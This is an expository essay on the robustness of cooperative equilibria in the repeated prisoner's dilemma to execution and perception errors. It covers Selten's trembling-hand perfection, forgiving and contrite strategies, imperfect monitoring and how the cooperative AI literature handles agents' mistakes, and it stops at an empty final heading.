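# The robustness of cooperative equilibria to agents' mistakes in cooperative AI

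## Trembles, errors and what it means for cooperation to be robust

Game theorists explain cooperation between self-interested parties largely by repetition. Two parties who will meet again can each make their future cooperation depend on what the other does now, and the prospect of losing that cooperation deters cheating. The standard version assumes that everyone carries out their plans without mistakes, but real agents make them. For example, a firm misprints a price, or a software agent sends the same order twice. A partner who takes the mistake for a betrayal may retaliate, and the retaliation can continue long after the mistake. Researchers in cooperative AI, the field that studies how artificial agents can work with each other and with people, face the same problem when they use this theory.

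### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D), and each earns the following:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T is the temptation to defect, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the payoff of mutual defection and S the payoff of the exploited cooperator. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), yet two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators would get 3 each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker came up with the story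 about prison sentences to explain the game to an audience of psychologists.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. When the game is played once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* shows that repeating the game doesn't change this if the players know which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Models of cooperation therefore use games with no known last round. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight players give to the next round's payoff relative to the present one's, and patient players have a δ close to 1. Payoffs below are discounted averages, scaled so that earning 3 in every round counts as 3.

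Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the game has no known last round. Suppose both players use grim trigger, which means they cooperate until anyone defects and then defect forever. Cooperating earns R each round. Defecting earns T once and P from then on, an average of (1−δ)T + δP. Neither player gains by defecting if δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), a threshold of 1/2 at these payoffs.

Nash's condition has a gap, because it tests only the course that play actually takes. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) gives an example in which player 1 can stay out of a market or enter it. Staying out gives player 1 a payoff of 1 and player 2 a payoff of 3. After entry, player 2 can fight, which leaves both with 0, or give way, which gives player 1 3 and player 2 1. "Stay out, because player 2 would fight" is a Nash equilibrium, but the threat is empty because, once player 1 has entered, player 2 does better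 by giving way. Reinhard Selten closed this gap in 1965 with subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points that nobody expects to reach. Grim trigger meets this requirement because, after a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, and the best reply to that is to defect.

### Two kinds of error

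An agent makes an execution error when it does something other than what its strategy prescribed, and a perception error when it misreads what another agent did. After an execution error, both players have the same record of events and can see that a defection took place, though perhaps not that it was an accident. After a perception error, their records differ, so when one player retaliates for a defection it thinks it saw, the other sees the retaliation as unprovoked.

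Execution errors and perception errors do almost equal damage under grim trigger. After an accidental defection, both players defect permanently from the next round. After a misread move, one player starts defecting permanently and the other follows a round later. But perception errors are much harder to analyse, because neither player knows what the other believes has happened. The rest of this section deals with execution errors, which are also the kind Selten's theory covers.

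### Selten's trembling hand

Subgame perfection describes what players would do after a deviation but doesn't explain how the deviation came about. Ten years after proposing it, Selten judged in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) that it left difficulties about the unreached parts of a game unsolved. He called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature, renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and defined a stricter one in which deviations actually happen.

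The construction, as van Damme sets it out, begins by adding mistakes to the rules. At each decision point a player suffers a moment of "momentary insanity" with some small probability ε. Some unspecified psychological mechanism then picks the action, and every available action c has a positive chance σ(c) of being the one. A player who means to choose c with probability s(c) therefore ends up choosing it with probability

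(1 − ε)·s(c) + ε·σ(c).

Each action c has a probability of at least ε·σ(c), however much the player wants to avoid it. Mistakes are independent across players and decision points, and their probability does not depend on what the player intended. Van Damme calls the game with these minimum probabilities the perturbed game. Play can reach every position in this game, so every threat has some chance of having to be carried out.

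The next step is to find the equilibria of the perturbed game, in which each player chooses the best intended strategy given that everyone may make mistakes. The mistake probabilities then shrink towards zero. If the equilibria of the perturbed games converge to some set of strategies in the original game, that set is a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

A small game illustrates the test. Two agents each decide whether to join a project or stay out. If both join, each gets 1; otherwise both get 0. Both staying out is a Nash equilibrium, since an agent who joins alone still gets 0. But staying out is weakly dominated, meaning that it never gives an agent more than joining does and sometimes gives less. If an agent who means to stay out joins by accident with some tiny probability η, then joining gives the other agent at least η on average, while staying out gives 0. Each agent therefore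 prefers to join, however small η is. In every perturbed game the agents stay out only by mistake, and as the probability of mistakes goes to 0, both join, so the equilibrium in which both stay out fails the test.

In general, when players choose once and simultaneously, no trembling-hand perfect equilibrium contains a weakly dominated strategy. With two players, every equilibrium without weakly dominated strategies is trembling-hand perfect. Selten also proved that every finite game in which players forget nothing has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and that every such equilibrium is subgame perfect.

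The test is weaker than its name suggests, though, because a set of strategies passes if it survives just one sequence of vanishing mistakes, however odd those mistakes are. Suppose we add a third action, "crash", to the joining game. An agent that crashes always loses 10, and the other agent loses 9 if it joined and 7 if it stayed out. No agent would crash on purpose. But if accidental crashes are as common as accidental joining, staying out becomes the safer choice, and the bad equilibrium in which both agents stay out now passes the test.

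Myerson (1978), in *Refinements of the Nash equilibrium concept*, addressed this with proper equilibrium, in which worse mistakes are rarer. For a small number ε, whenever one action gives a player a lower payoff than another, the player must choose the worse action at most ε times as often as the better one. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such behaviour as ε goes to zero. In the example, crashing is a far worse mistake than joining, so accidental crashes become negligible compared with accidental joining, which again rules out the equilibrium in which both players stay out. Every game of this kind has a proper equilibrium, and every proper equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect.

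Myerson reasons that people take more care to avoid mistakes that would hurt them more. This is plausible for a careful person but less obviously true of any other agent, and the definition does not explain where the care comes from. *Fall back proper equilibrium* (2017) makes the same criticism, that the players are passive and nothing justifies the assumption that severe mistakes are much rarer.

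Whose mistakes a player should guard against is also an open question. Van Damme gives a game in which player 1 can secure a payoff of 1 by making two moves correctly, or can leave the second move to player 2, whose interests are aligned with player 1's. Selten's concept allows player 1 to hand over the move for fear of making a mistake later, even though keeping it guarantees a payoff of 1 if player 1 follows the plan. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) starts from the same defect, which is that Selten's concept no longer excludes dominated strategies when players move in sequence. In van Damme's alternative, quasi-perfect equilibrium, players guard against the mistakes of others but ignore their own future ones. For a machine with a known failure rate, ignoring its own future mistakes seems a stranger assumption than guarding against them.

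For repeated games, the most important assumption is that a mistake carries no information about future play. A player who has just slipped is no more likely to slip again, and the others go on expecting sensible play after any number of mistakes. Van Damme reports a long dispute over this assumption. Ken Binmore objected that human rationality may depart from the ideal in systematic ways, and urged theorists to model the thinking behind the errors. It is an empirical question whether AI systems' errors are closer than people's to independent slips. AI researchers have already adopted the concept of trembling-hand perfection. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines it, along with subgame perfection, for multi-agent influence diagrams, which are graphs that show how the decisions and payoffs of several agents depend on one another.

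### Grim trigger keeps its incentives and loses its payoffs

Selten's test concerns incentives, specifically whether the strategies are still best replies when mistakes can happen. People who build or rely on cooperating agents usually also care whether the agents still earn the payoffs of cooperation. Both properties are called "robustness", but an equilibrium can be fully robust in one sense and not at all in the other.

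Mistakes can be modelled in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by having each player's intended action flip independently with probability ε in each round. Both players see the resulting actions. This is a perturbed game in Selten's sense, except that it has no end and the error rate is the same everywhere. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2018) uses the same set-up.

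Suppose both players use grim trigger. Once anyone has defected, the future no longer depends on what either player does, so defecting is the best reply. While the record is clean, a player tempted to defect compares a gain now with a loss later. The gain is T−R if the partner cooperates as intended and P−S if the partner's hand slips. The loss is the value of a clean record, which may not have lasted long anyway. Cooperating is the best reply if

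δ(1−ε)(1−2ε)(R−P) / [1 − δ(1−ε)²] ≥ (1−ε)(T−R) + ε(P−S).

With ε = 0 this reduces to the earlier threshold of 1/2. With ε = 0.01 the threshold rises to about 0.511, so a 1% error rate barely changes the incentives. For players who are almost perfectly patient, grim trigger remains an equilibrium until the error rate gets close to 25%.

The payoffs are another matter. A round in which both players mean to cooperate passes without error with probability (1−ε)², so the first error comes on average after 1/[1 − (1−ε)²] rounds, or roughly 1/(2ε). At ε = 0.01 that is about 50 rounds. From then on both players intend to defect forever, and they earn on average

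U = (1−ε)²P + ε(1−ε)(T+S) + ε²R,

which is 1.03 at this error rate. A round that starts with a clean record is worth (1−2ε)(R−P) more than that. The share of such rounds, with early rounds weighted more heavily as δ requires, is

w = (1−δ) / [1 − δ(1−ε)²].

The average discounted payoff is therefore U + w(1−2ε)(R−P). For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, w is about a third and the payoff is 1.69. The two players lose about two thirds of what they would have gained by cooperating instead of both defecting, even though their strategies form an equilibrium.

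| Error rate | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | 2.69 | 1.69 | 1.12 |
| ε = 0.001 | 2.96 | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| ε = 0.0001 | 3.00 | 2.96 | 2.67 |

The payoff climbs to 3 down each column, as errors become rarer and patience stays fixed. It falls towards U, or about 1, along each row, as patience grows and the error rate stays fixed. The result for patient players who rarely make mistakes therefore depends on which quantity goes to its limit first. Roughly, the payoff depends on r, the ratio of the error rate ε to 1−δ. When ε and 1−δ are both small, the payoff is close to P + (R−P)/(1+2r). Along the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right, r is 0.1 and the formula gives 2.67, which is why the payoff barely changes there. With r = 1, as at ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.999, the formula gives 1.67.

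Selten's limit, in which the error rate goes to zero, runs down the columns of the table. It suits his purpose, which was to find which equilibria make sense among rational players whose mistakes are vanishingly rare. But it is the wrong limit for predicting how two agents with a fixed error rate will fare over a long relationship. Patience makes grim trigger's threat effective, but it also puts more weight on the rounds after a mistake has triggered the punishment.

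The test does not favour cooperation either. A pair of players who always defect passes it at every error rate below one half and every level of patience, because neither can influence the other. Once errors occur, strategies differ in how much they earn, and this affects stability when players can switch strategies. Dal Bó and Pujals study a population in which strategies spread when they earn more than the average. Without errors, any strategy has rivals that differ from it only after events that never occur, so the rivals earn the same and are not driven out. Errors break these ties by making every event possible. As players become very patient and errors very rare, strategies that never forgive, such as grim trigger, earn less than strategies that do, and the share of rivals needed to displace grim trigger has no guaranteed minimum. The same holds for always defecting.

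### Tit-for-tat after a single error

A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This seems like the obvious remedy, since it punishes each defection only once. Without errors, two such players cooperate forever, and at these payoffs their strategies form a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least 2/3.

If one player defects by accident, the other copies the defection in the next round, while the player who slipped copies the other's earlier cooperation. They keep swapping moves each round until another error happens, and each averages (T+S)/2 = 2.5 a round. *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics of Strategic Games* (2017) uses this alternation, (C,D), (D,C), (C,D) and so on, as its example of a Nash equilibrium that is not subgame perfect. Cooperation returns if the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, but if the player due to cooperate defects by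 mistake, both defect until the next error.

A sensible player would follow tit-for-tat if they could never gain by changing one move and then returning to the strategy. In a discounted game, a player who can't gain from any single change of this kind can't gain from a longer deviation either. A tit-for-tat player's move depends only on the last round, so there are four cases to check.

After mutual cooperation, following tit-for-tat earns R in every round, while a single defection leads to alternating payoffs of T and S, starting with T. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if R(1+δ) ≥ T + δS. After a round in which only the partner defected, the player chooses between the same two payoff sequences, but tit-for-tat now prescribes defection, so the inequality must be reversed. The remaining two cases compare the alternation that starts with S to permanent mutual defection, and they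 also require opposite inequalities.

| Last round (own move, partner's move) | Tit-for-tat prescribes | No gain from deviating if | At payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | C | δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S) | δ ≥ 2/3 |
| C, D | D | δ ≤ (T−R)/(R−S) | δ ≤ 2/3 |
| D, C | C | δ ≥ (P−S)/(T−P) | δ ≥ 1/4 |
| D, D | D | δ ≤ (P−S)/(T−P) | δ ≤ 1/4 |

The first two rows require δ to be exactly 2/3 and the last two require it to be exactly 1/4, so no discount factor satisfies all four. According to Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect*, the strategy is subgame perfect at exactly one value of δ, which is true for some payoffs but not for these. The two required values of δ are equal exactly when T + S = R + P, that is, when a player gains the same amount by defecting whether the other player cooperates or defects. Here T + S is 5 and R + P is 4.

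Tit-for-tat fails because a player who has just suffered a defection and cares about the future does better to let it pass, since retaliating loses the partner's cooperation in the next round. When players make errors, such defections actually occur, so tit-for-tat is no longer a Nash equilibrium either. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, cooperating against a tit-for-tat player lowers the current round's payoff by at most 2 and adds at least δ(1−2ε)(R−S), about 2.9, from the next. The best reply to tit-for-tat is therefore to cooperate unconditionally. But the best reply to unconditional cooperation is to always defect, so that pairing is not an equilibrium either.

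Tit-for-tat does preserve more of the payoff than grim trigger. With independent errors, each player's move slowly becomes as random as a coin flip, and in the long run the four outcomes are equally common at any positive error rate below one half. Very patient players therefore end up with (T+R+P+S)/4 = 2.25. At ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.99, the average discounted payoff is about 2.53, against 1.69 for grim trigger. Grim trigger thus earns much less, even though it is an equilibrium under noise and tit-for-tat is not. Combining a higher payoff with equilibrium requires strategies that forgive in a way players have no reason to abandon.

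## Forgiveness and imperfect monitoring in repeated games with noise

When one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they start retaliating against each other. Only another error can end the retaliation, and a later error eventually starts it again. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that this greatly lowers their payoff however rare the errors are, and that some unconditional generosity restores it.

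A short calculation explains the damage. Let p be the probability that a player cooperates after the partner cooperated, and q the probability after the partner defected. If both players have the same p and q, the share s of cooperative moves settles where s = ps + q(1−s), which gives

s = q / (1 − p + q).

With errors, tit-for-tat has p = 1−ε and q = ε, so s is 1/2 whatever the error rate. *Direct Reciprocity*, a chapter of Karl Sigmund's *The Calculus of Selfishness*, adds that the two players' moves become independent. This accounts for tit-for-tat's long-run average payoff of 2.25. As Grim (1996) notes in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players who chose at random would do just as well. Rarer errors only delay the decline. If agents sometimes fail to cooperate but never cooperate by accident, q is 0, so two tit-for-tat players end up defecting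 forever.

### Generous tit-for-tat

The obvious remedy is to raise q. A generous tit-for-tat player always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with a fixed probability q. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner but also makes defection cheaper for the partner. How much is safe depends on what the partner could do instead of cooperating. A generous player reacts only to the last move, so a very patient partner has just three plans to compare when errors are rare:

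- Always cooperating earns R.
- Always defecting earns T with probability q and P otherwise. This beats R only if q exceeds (R−P)/(T−P), which is 1/2 here.
- Alternating earns T in one round and then, on the return to cooperation, R with probability q and S otherwise. This beats R only if q exceeds 1 − (T−R)/(R−S), which is 1/3 here.

The greatest safe forgiveness probability is therefore

min{1 − (T−R)/(R−S), (R−P)/(T−P)} = 1/3.

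At ε = 0.01, two players who forgive a third of defections cooperate in about 97% of moves and average 2.97. Each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, so one slip leads to about three defections in all, itself included. Forgiving only one defection in ten would bring cooperation to 92%. (Errors lower the safe limit itself a little, to about 0.325 at this error rate.)

This solves the payoff problem but not the incentive problem. Below the limit, the best reply to a generous player is to cooperate in every round, even after that player has defected. A player who retaliates loses more than it gains, as it would against tit-for-tat. A population of generous players can keep defectors out, but each member would do better by forgiving every defection.

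Simulations show both the appeal of generosity and this weakness. Nowak and Sigmund (1992) started with 100 random combinations of p and q and let the combinations that earned more become more common. According to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, their early runs favoured generous strategies only because a faulty random number generator produced too many strategies close to tit-for-tat. Once Nowak corrected it, defectors took over. When tit-for-tat players made up about 1% of the starting population, defectors first wiped out the players they could exploit, but tit-for-tat players then displaced the defectors. Generous players who forgave about a third of defections later replaced the tit-for-tat players.

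Grim reproduced the result at payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 with 121 strategies. Near-copies of tit-for-tat had all but eliminated the defectors by generation 250, and strategies that forgave 10%, 20% and finally 30% of defections then took over in turn. But the 30% strategy had earlier fallen below a trillionth of its initial share, so it would have died out in a real population without hundreds of trillions of individuals. When Grim placed the players on a grid where they met only their neighbours, the best forgiveness rate appeared to be two thirds. One third is thus the most that two patient players can safely forgive, but evolution need not lead to that rate.

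Evolution need not stop at generosity. Unconditional cooperators do well among forgiving players, but once they are common, defectors can exploit them. *Direct Reciprocity* gives numbers for the equivalent cycle with plain tit-for-tat, in a population of 100 where cooperating gives the partner 2.5 times what the cooperator gives up. If the only strategies are tit-for-tat and constant defection, tit-for-tat makes up 97% of the population in the long run. If players may also cooperate unconditionally, constant defectors make up 64%.

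### Strategies that repair their own mistakes

A player using win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a high payoff and switches after a low one. Suppose both players use this rule and player 2 defects by accident. Player 1 earns 0 and switches to defection, while player 2 earns 5 and keeps defecting. Both then earn 1, so both switch, and cooperation resumes two rounds after the mistake. Against an unconditional cooperator, a player using the rule who defects by accident earns 5 and keeps defecting, so unconditional cooperators cannot spread. Nowak and Sigmund's *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993) reports that the strategy was unexpectedly successful in longer simulations with mutation.

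The stability of win-stay, lose-shift depends on the payoffs. Against a player using this strategy, a deliberate defection earns T and then P, while cooperating would have earned R twice. Deterrence therefore requires 2R > T + P, but here both sides equal 6, so any impatience or any positive error rate makes defecting slightly better. A constant defector also does well, averaging 3 per round against the win-stay, lose-shift player's 0.5, because that player returns to cooperation every other round. Dal Bó and Pujals proved that win-stay, lose-shift can repel invasions up to a fixed size by any mixture of rivals when players are patient and mistakes are rare, but this cannot hold at payoffs where the strategy is not a best reply to itself.

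Contrite tit-for-tat does better at these payoffs. It tracks which players are in good standing. A player loses good standing by defecting against someone who has it, and regains it by cooperating. Players defect only when they are in good standing and their partner is not. After a slip, the offender cooperates and accepts one retaliation, and then both cooperate again. *Direct Reciprocity* shows that this strategy is always a best reply to itself when players are patient enough. At payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 without errors, δ must be at least 2/3, which is the same threshold at which tit-for-tat was only a Nash equilibrium.

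The table gives long-run results at ε = 0.01 when both players use the same strategy.

| Strategy | Cooperative moves | Average payoff | Equilibrium for patient players? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1% | 1.03 | Yes |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 2.25 | No |
| Generous tit-for-tat (q = 1/3) | 97% | 2.97 | No |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 97% | 2.95 | No, by a small margin |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 98% | 2.98 | Yes |

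These figures are for execution errors. Contrition fails after a perception error, because each player can then believe that they are in good standing and the other is not. Both defect, each thinking it justified. Win-stay, lose-shift players recover from a perception error after a round of mutual defection, much as they do from an execution error.

### What people do when moves can misfire

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 people at Harvard play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for money. Cooperating cost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8, and in the main treatments the computer flipped each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when their own move had been flipped, but they saw only the partner's final move, not the intended one.

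When cooperating gave the partner only 3 points, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. In the other three treatments, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. They were also slow to retaliate, cooperating in about two thirds of the rounds that followed a partner's first defection. At the highest benefit, this leniency rose from 42% without errors to 77% with an error rate of 1/16. Overall cooperation was similar in those two conditions, at 78% and 82%, but fell to 59% when the error rate was 1/8.

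Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which of 20 strategies best fitted the choices. They found no sign of win-stay, lose-shift, even at the highest benefit, where it is an equilibrium. The common cooperative strategies retaliated only after two or three defections. Many players could therefore look back further than one round, which the simulations of reactive strategies do not allow. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) finds that longer memory favours cooperation across a population, provided that relationships last long enough for players to use it.

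People's behaviour was not close to an equilibrium, though. Constant defectors made up an estimated 14% to 29% of players in the four main treatments. One popular strategy, defecting only after two defections in a row, loses to a partner who alternates between cooperating and defecting. The games were also short, about eight rounds on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about long relationships. *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, lists one successful replication, by Camerer and colleagues (2016).

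### When mistakes help

Errors can even create a cooperative equilibrium, as one strategy in the experiment shows. Its users cooperate until two consecutive rounds contain a defection, and then defect forever. A player could defect once against it without being punished if there were no errors, but errors make that first defection risky, because an accidental defection in the next round would end cooperation for good. At the highest benefit in the experiment, this risk makes the strategy an equilibrium.

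Errors can also help cooperation by breaking ties between strategies, an idea that goes back to Boyd (1989). *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (Choi and Huhh, 2021) applies this idea to groups of conditional cooperators who differ in how many defections they tolerate before they stop contributing. Without mistakes, strict and tolerant cooperators are indistinguishable, so tolerant ones can become common by chance, and defectors then invade. With mistakes, strict cooperators stop contributing after someone slips, while tolerant ones keep contributing after the others have stopped, so the tolerant ones earn less and do not become common.

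In Choi and Huhh's model, mistakes protect the strict cooperators' strategy but also shorten cooperation, which removes much of the strategy's payoff. A group of four strict cooperators whose game continues with probability 0.99 would cooperate for 100 rounds on average without errors, but for only about 20 at a 1% error rate.

Mistakes do not reliably select for cooperation either. Eriksson and Lindgren, in *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games*, found that mistakes pushed evolution towards more cooperative strategies when payoffs changed from round to round. But in Boyd's model, uncooperative strategies are stable too. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) studied a game where players take turns to move. They found a cooperative mixture of strategies led by a forgiving one, but also equilibria of constant defection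 and of grim trigger.

### The cost of false alarms

So far both players have known which moves took place, but players often see only the consequences of each other's moves. Green and Porter (1984) studied a cartel whose members observe the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that someone has cheated or that demand is weak. The firms deter cheating by answering low prices with temporary price wars, which they must fight even when nobody has cheated.

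Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) analysed the simplest version, in which both players see the same signal, good or bad. The bad signal has probability α if both cooperate and β if one defects, so a defection makes it L = β/α times as likely. The payoffs are averages, since a player who knew they had earned exactly 0 could infer the partner's move.

Suppose a bad signal lowers both players' future average payoff from v to v−x, for instance by starting a spell of mutual defection with some probability. If both cooperate, then

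v = (1−δ)R + δ(v − αx).

Defecting gains g = T−R now and raises the chance of punishment from α to β. To deter it, x must satisfy

δ(β−α)x ≥ (1−δ)g.

The best choice is the smallest x that works, because false alarms make every punishment costly. Substituting it into the equation for v gives

v = R − αg/(β−α) = R − g/(L−1).

With a 10% false-alarm rate and 60% detection, L is 6 and g is 2, so the players get 2.6 instead of 3. They need a δ of at least 5/7 for the punishment to be severe enough, but above that threshold the payoff does not depend on δ, so more patience recovers none of the lost 0.4. More patient players can punish less often or for a smaller share of the future, but the expected punishment must still outweigh the same gain g, and false alarms impose a fixed fraction of that punishment on players who did nothing wrong.

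Better signals would raise the payoff to 2.75 if detection rose to 90%, or to about 2.82 if false alarms were halved to 5%.

The loss arises because a bad signal does not reveal who defected, so any punishment hurts both players. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed how to avoid this loss when the signals let players statistically distinguish one player's deviation from the other's. The players can then punish by shifting future payoffs from the suspect to the partner. False alarms still occur, but they mostly move payoffs between the players rather than reduce the total. For very patient players, each shift is small compared with the whole future, and the loss shrinks towards zero. Under the paper's conditions, patient players can get arbitrarily close to any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than they could guarantee themselves.

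Contrite tit-for-tat is a small example of such a transfer. The player who made the mistake takes 0 for a round while the partner takes 5, so the pair earns 1 point less than under mutual cooperation. A round of mutual defection would earn them 4 points less. Execution errors with visible moves also count as imperfect public monitoring, since everyone sees the same noisy evidence of what the others intended. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that their experiment met the conditions of the 1994 theorem.

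### Private signals and exact indifference

Perception errors make the signals private, so each player sees only their own. Suppose both players are expected to cooperate and one of them sees a bad signal. That player should conclude that the signal is probably a false alarm and the partner has noticed nothing wrong. Punishing would then only start a conflict, but if nobody acts on bad signals, nothing deters defection.

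Ely and Välimäki (2002) avoided this problem by constructing "belief-free" equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma, in which players' beliefs are irrelevant. Each player randomises so that the partner gets the same long-run payoff from cooperating or defecting, whatever has happened before. Because both players are always indifferent, neither needs to work out what the other saw, and each is willing to randomise in the way that keeps the other indifferent.

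The equalizer strategies in *Direct Reciprocity* show how this can work when moves are visible. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such strategy always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and forgives a defection with probability 1/3 if it was exploited and 2/3 if both players defected. Against it, a patient constant cooperator earns 3 a round. A constant defector meets cooperation half the time, so it also averages (5+1)/2 = 3.

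Ely and Välimäki proved that patient players can come close to full cooperation in this way if their private signals are accurate enough. Sugaya (2022) extended the folk theorem to private monitoring without requiring nearly accurate signals or communication between the players. The theorem holds for almost all games in which the signals are varied enough.

Exact indifference is a weak foundation because an indifferent player has no reason to randomise with the required probabilities. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) added small private shocks to the payoffs, so that players would almost always strictly prefer one move. They found that with these shocks, equilibria with one round of memory cannot approximate Ely and Välimäki's one-round equilibria, but equilibria with unlimited memory can. Heller (2017) showed that essentially no belief-free equilibrium is evolutionarily stable.

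*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) makes a related argument about populations whose members meet a new partner each round and see a few of that partner's past moves. Full cooperation is impossible in equilibrium if a small share of agents is committed to fixed behaviour and defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, as it does here (2 against 1). This result doesn't carry over directly to two agents in a lasting relationship, where each can respond to the other's behaviour.

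### Which equilibrium to play

Even a robust equilibrium helps only if the players reach it. Constant defection is also an equilibrium in all these repeated games, so folk theorems do not predict that cooperation will occur, as Fudenberg and colleagues note. Eriksson and Lindgren likewise note that the theorems do not predict how players would reach any particular equilibrium.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when both have sensible ways of dealing with errors. Suppose a contrite tit-for-tat player's win-stay, lose-shift partner defects by accident. In the next round, the contrite player retaliates and the partner, having earned 5, defects again. The partner then switches to cooperation, but the contrite player is still punishing the second defection. Having earned 0, the partner switches back to defection as the contrite player returns to cooperation, and the three rounds repeat until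 another error breaks the pattern. Each player averages 2 a round, less than in a feud between two tit-for-tat players. Yet either player would have restored cooperation within two rounds if paired with a copy of itself.

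## How cooperative AI research treats mistakes by artificial agents

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed cooperative AI as a research field of its own, organised around understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It mentions accidental defection only briefly, in a passage on the merits of tit-for-tat, where it says that the strategy's forgiveness "may allow the players to recover cooperation after a mistake". Elsewhere it calls tit-for-tat a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, but both claims need qualifying.

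### Tit-for-tat in the founding agenda

Tit-for-tat can recover from a mistake if the partner uses a more forgiving strategy. But in the most natural case, both players use tit-for-tat, and after a mistake they keep retaliating against each other until another mistake stops them.

The second statement is true at only one discount factor. Dafoe and colleagues use the payoffs T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5. Because T + S equals R + P, the conditions for subgame perfection can all hold, but only when δ is exactly (T−R)/(R−S) = 1/3. At any higher δ, a player would rather let a defection pass than retaliate. Grim trigger would have been a correct example, since at these payoffs it is subgame perfect for every δ from 1/3 upwards.

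Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) state in a footnote to *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that mutual tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect. Their payoffs (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) also satisfy T + S = R + P, so their statement has the same single exception, at δ = 1/3. This doesn't affect either paper's broader claim that repetition can sustain cooperation. But a designer who relied on the 2020 agenda might wrongly expect two patient tit-for-tat agents to repair their own mistakes and to have good reason to retaliate when the strategy requires it.

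Dafoe and colleagues come closer to the problem of robustness when they list ways in which cooperation between machines may differ from cooperation between people. One is "sensitivity to narrow strategy profiles", for which they cite work on the cooking game Overcooked. A strategy profile is a combination of strategies, one for each player, and the concern is that agents may cooperate well with particular partners and badly with others. They do not develop the point, though they mention self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles and struggled with assertive human drivers. The failed pairing of contrite tit-for-tat with win-stay, lose-shift is a small example of the same problem, although there the mismatch appears only after a player makes a mistake.

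They also mention that tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors could serve as evidence after an accident, although they don't connect this to repeated games. If an agent in a repeated game could prove that its defection was a malfunction, its partner would no longer have to risk either punishing an accident or excusing a deliberate defection.

### Errors in the later agendas

Jesse Clifton's 2020 agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation includes an example that is close to an execution error. Two robots show each other their source code and then each press a button to cooperate or defect. Even if the code outputs "cooperate", the robot may not press the corresponding button. Clifton calls this a "credibility gap" and asks how agents could verify that the action matches the output. Verification would deal with a robot built to cheat, but the agenda's sections on credibility and bargaining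 do not discuss how a partner should respond to a robot that usually works and occasionally misses the button. Clifton does warn there that one proposed way of avoiding threats fails if the agents' estimates of each other's payoffs differ slightly.

Conitzer and Oesterheld also call cooperation in repeated games "rather brittle", but for reasons unrelated to mistakes. In a model by Moon and Conitzer, news of a defection spreads through a social network, and a gradual change in patience or in the benefit of cooperating can switch the whole population from full cooperation to none. Conitzer and Oesterheld do not discuss accidental moves in repeated games.

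Errors are more prominent in the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that errors acceptable in a single agent could compound in a network of agents. They list risks including error propagation, correlated failures among similar agents, and mistaken commitments. These differ from Selten's trembles, which are independent and do not help predict what happens next. The list does not include retaliation after an accidental defection.

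Some recent theory does not model mistakes. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proved that agents that learn from past play and come to respond well to what they have learned eventually get close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. In the model, every agent sees every action exactly, and only the payoffs are noisy. The guarantee also covers only the path that play actually takes, so it does not establish how the agents would respond to a defection that has not yet occurred. Both cooperation and permanent mutual defection satisfy the guarantee.

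### Programs that read each other's code

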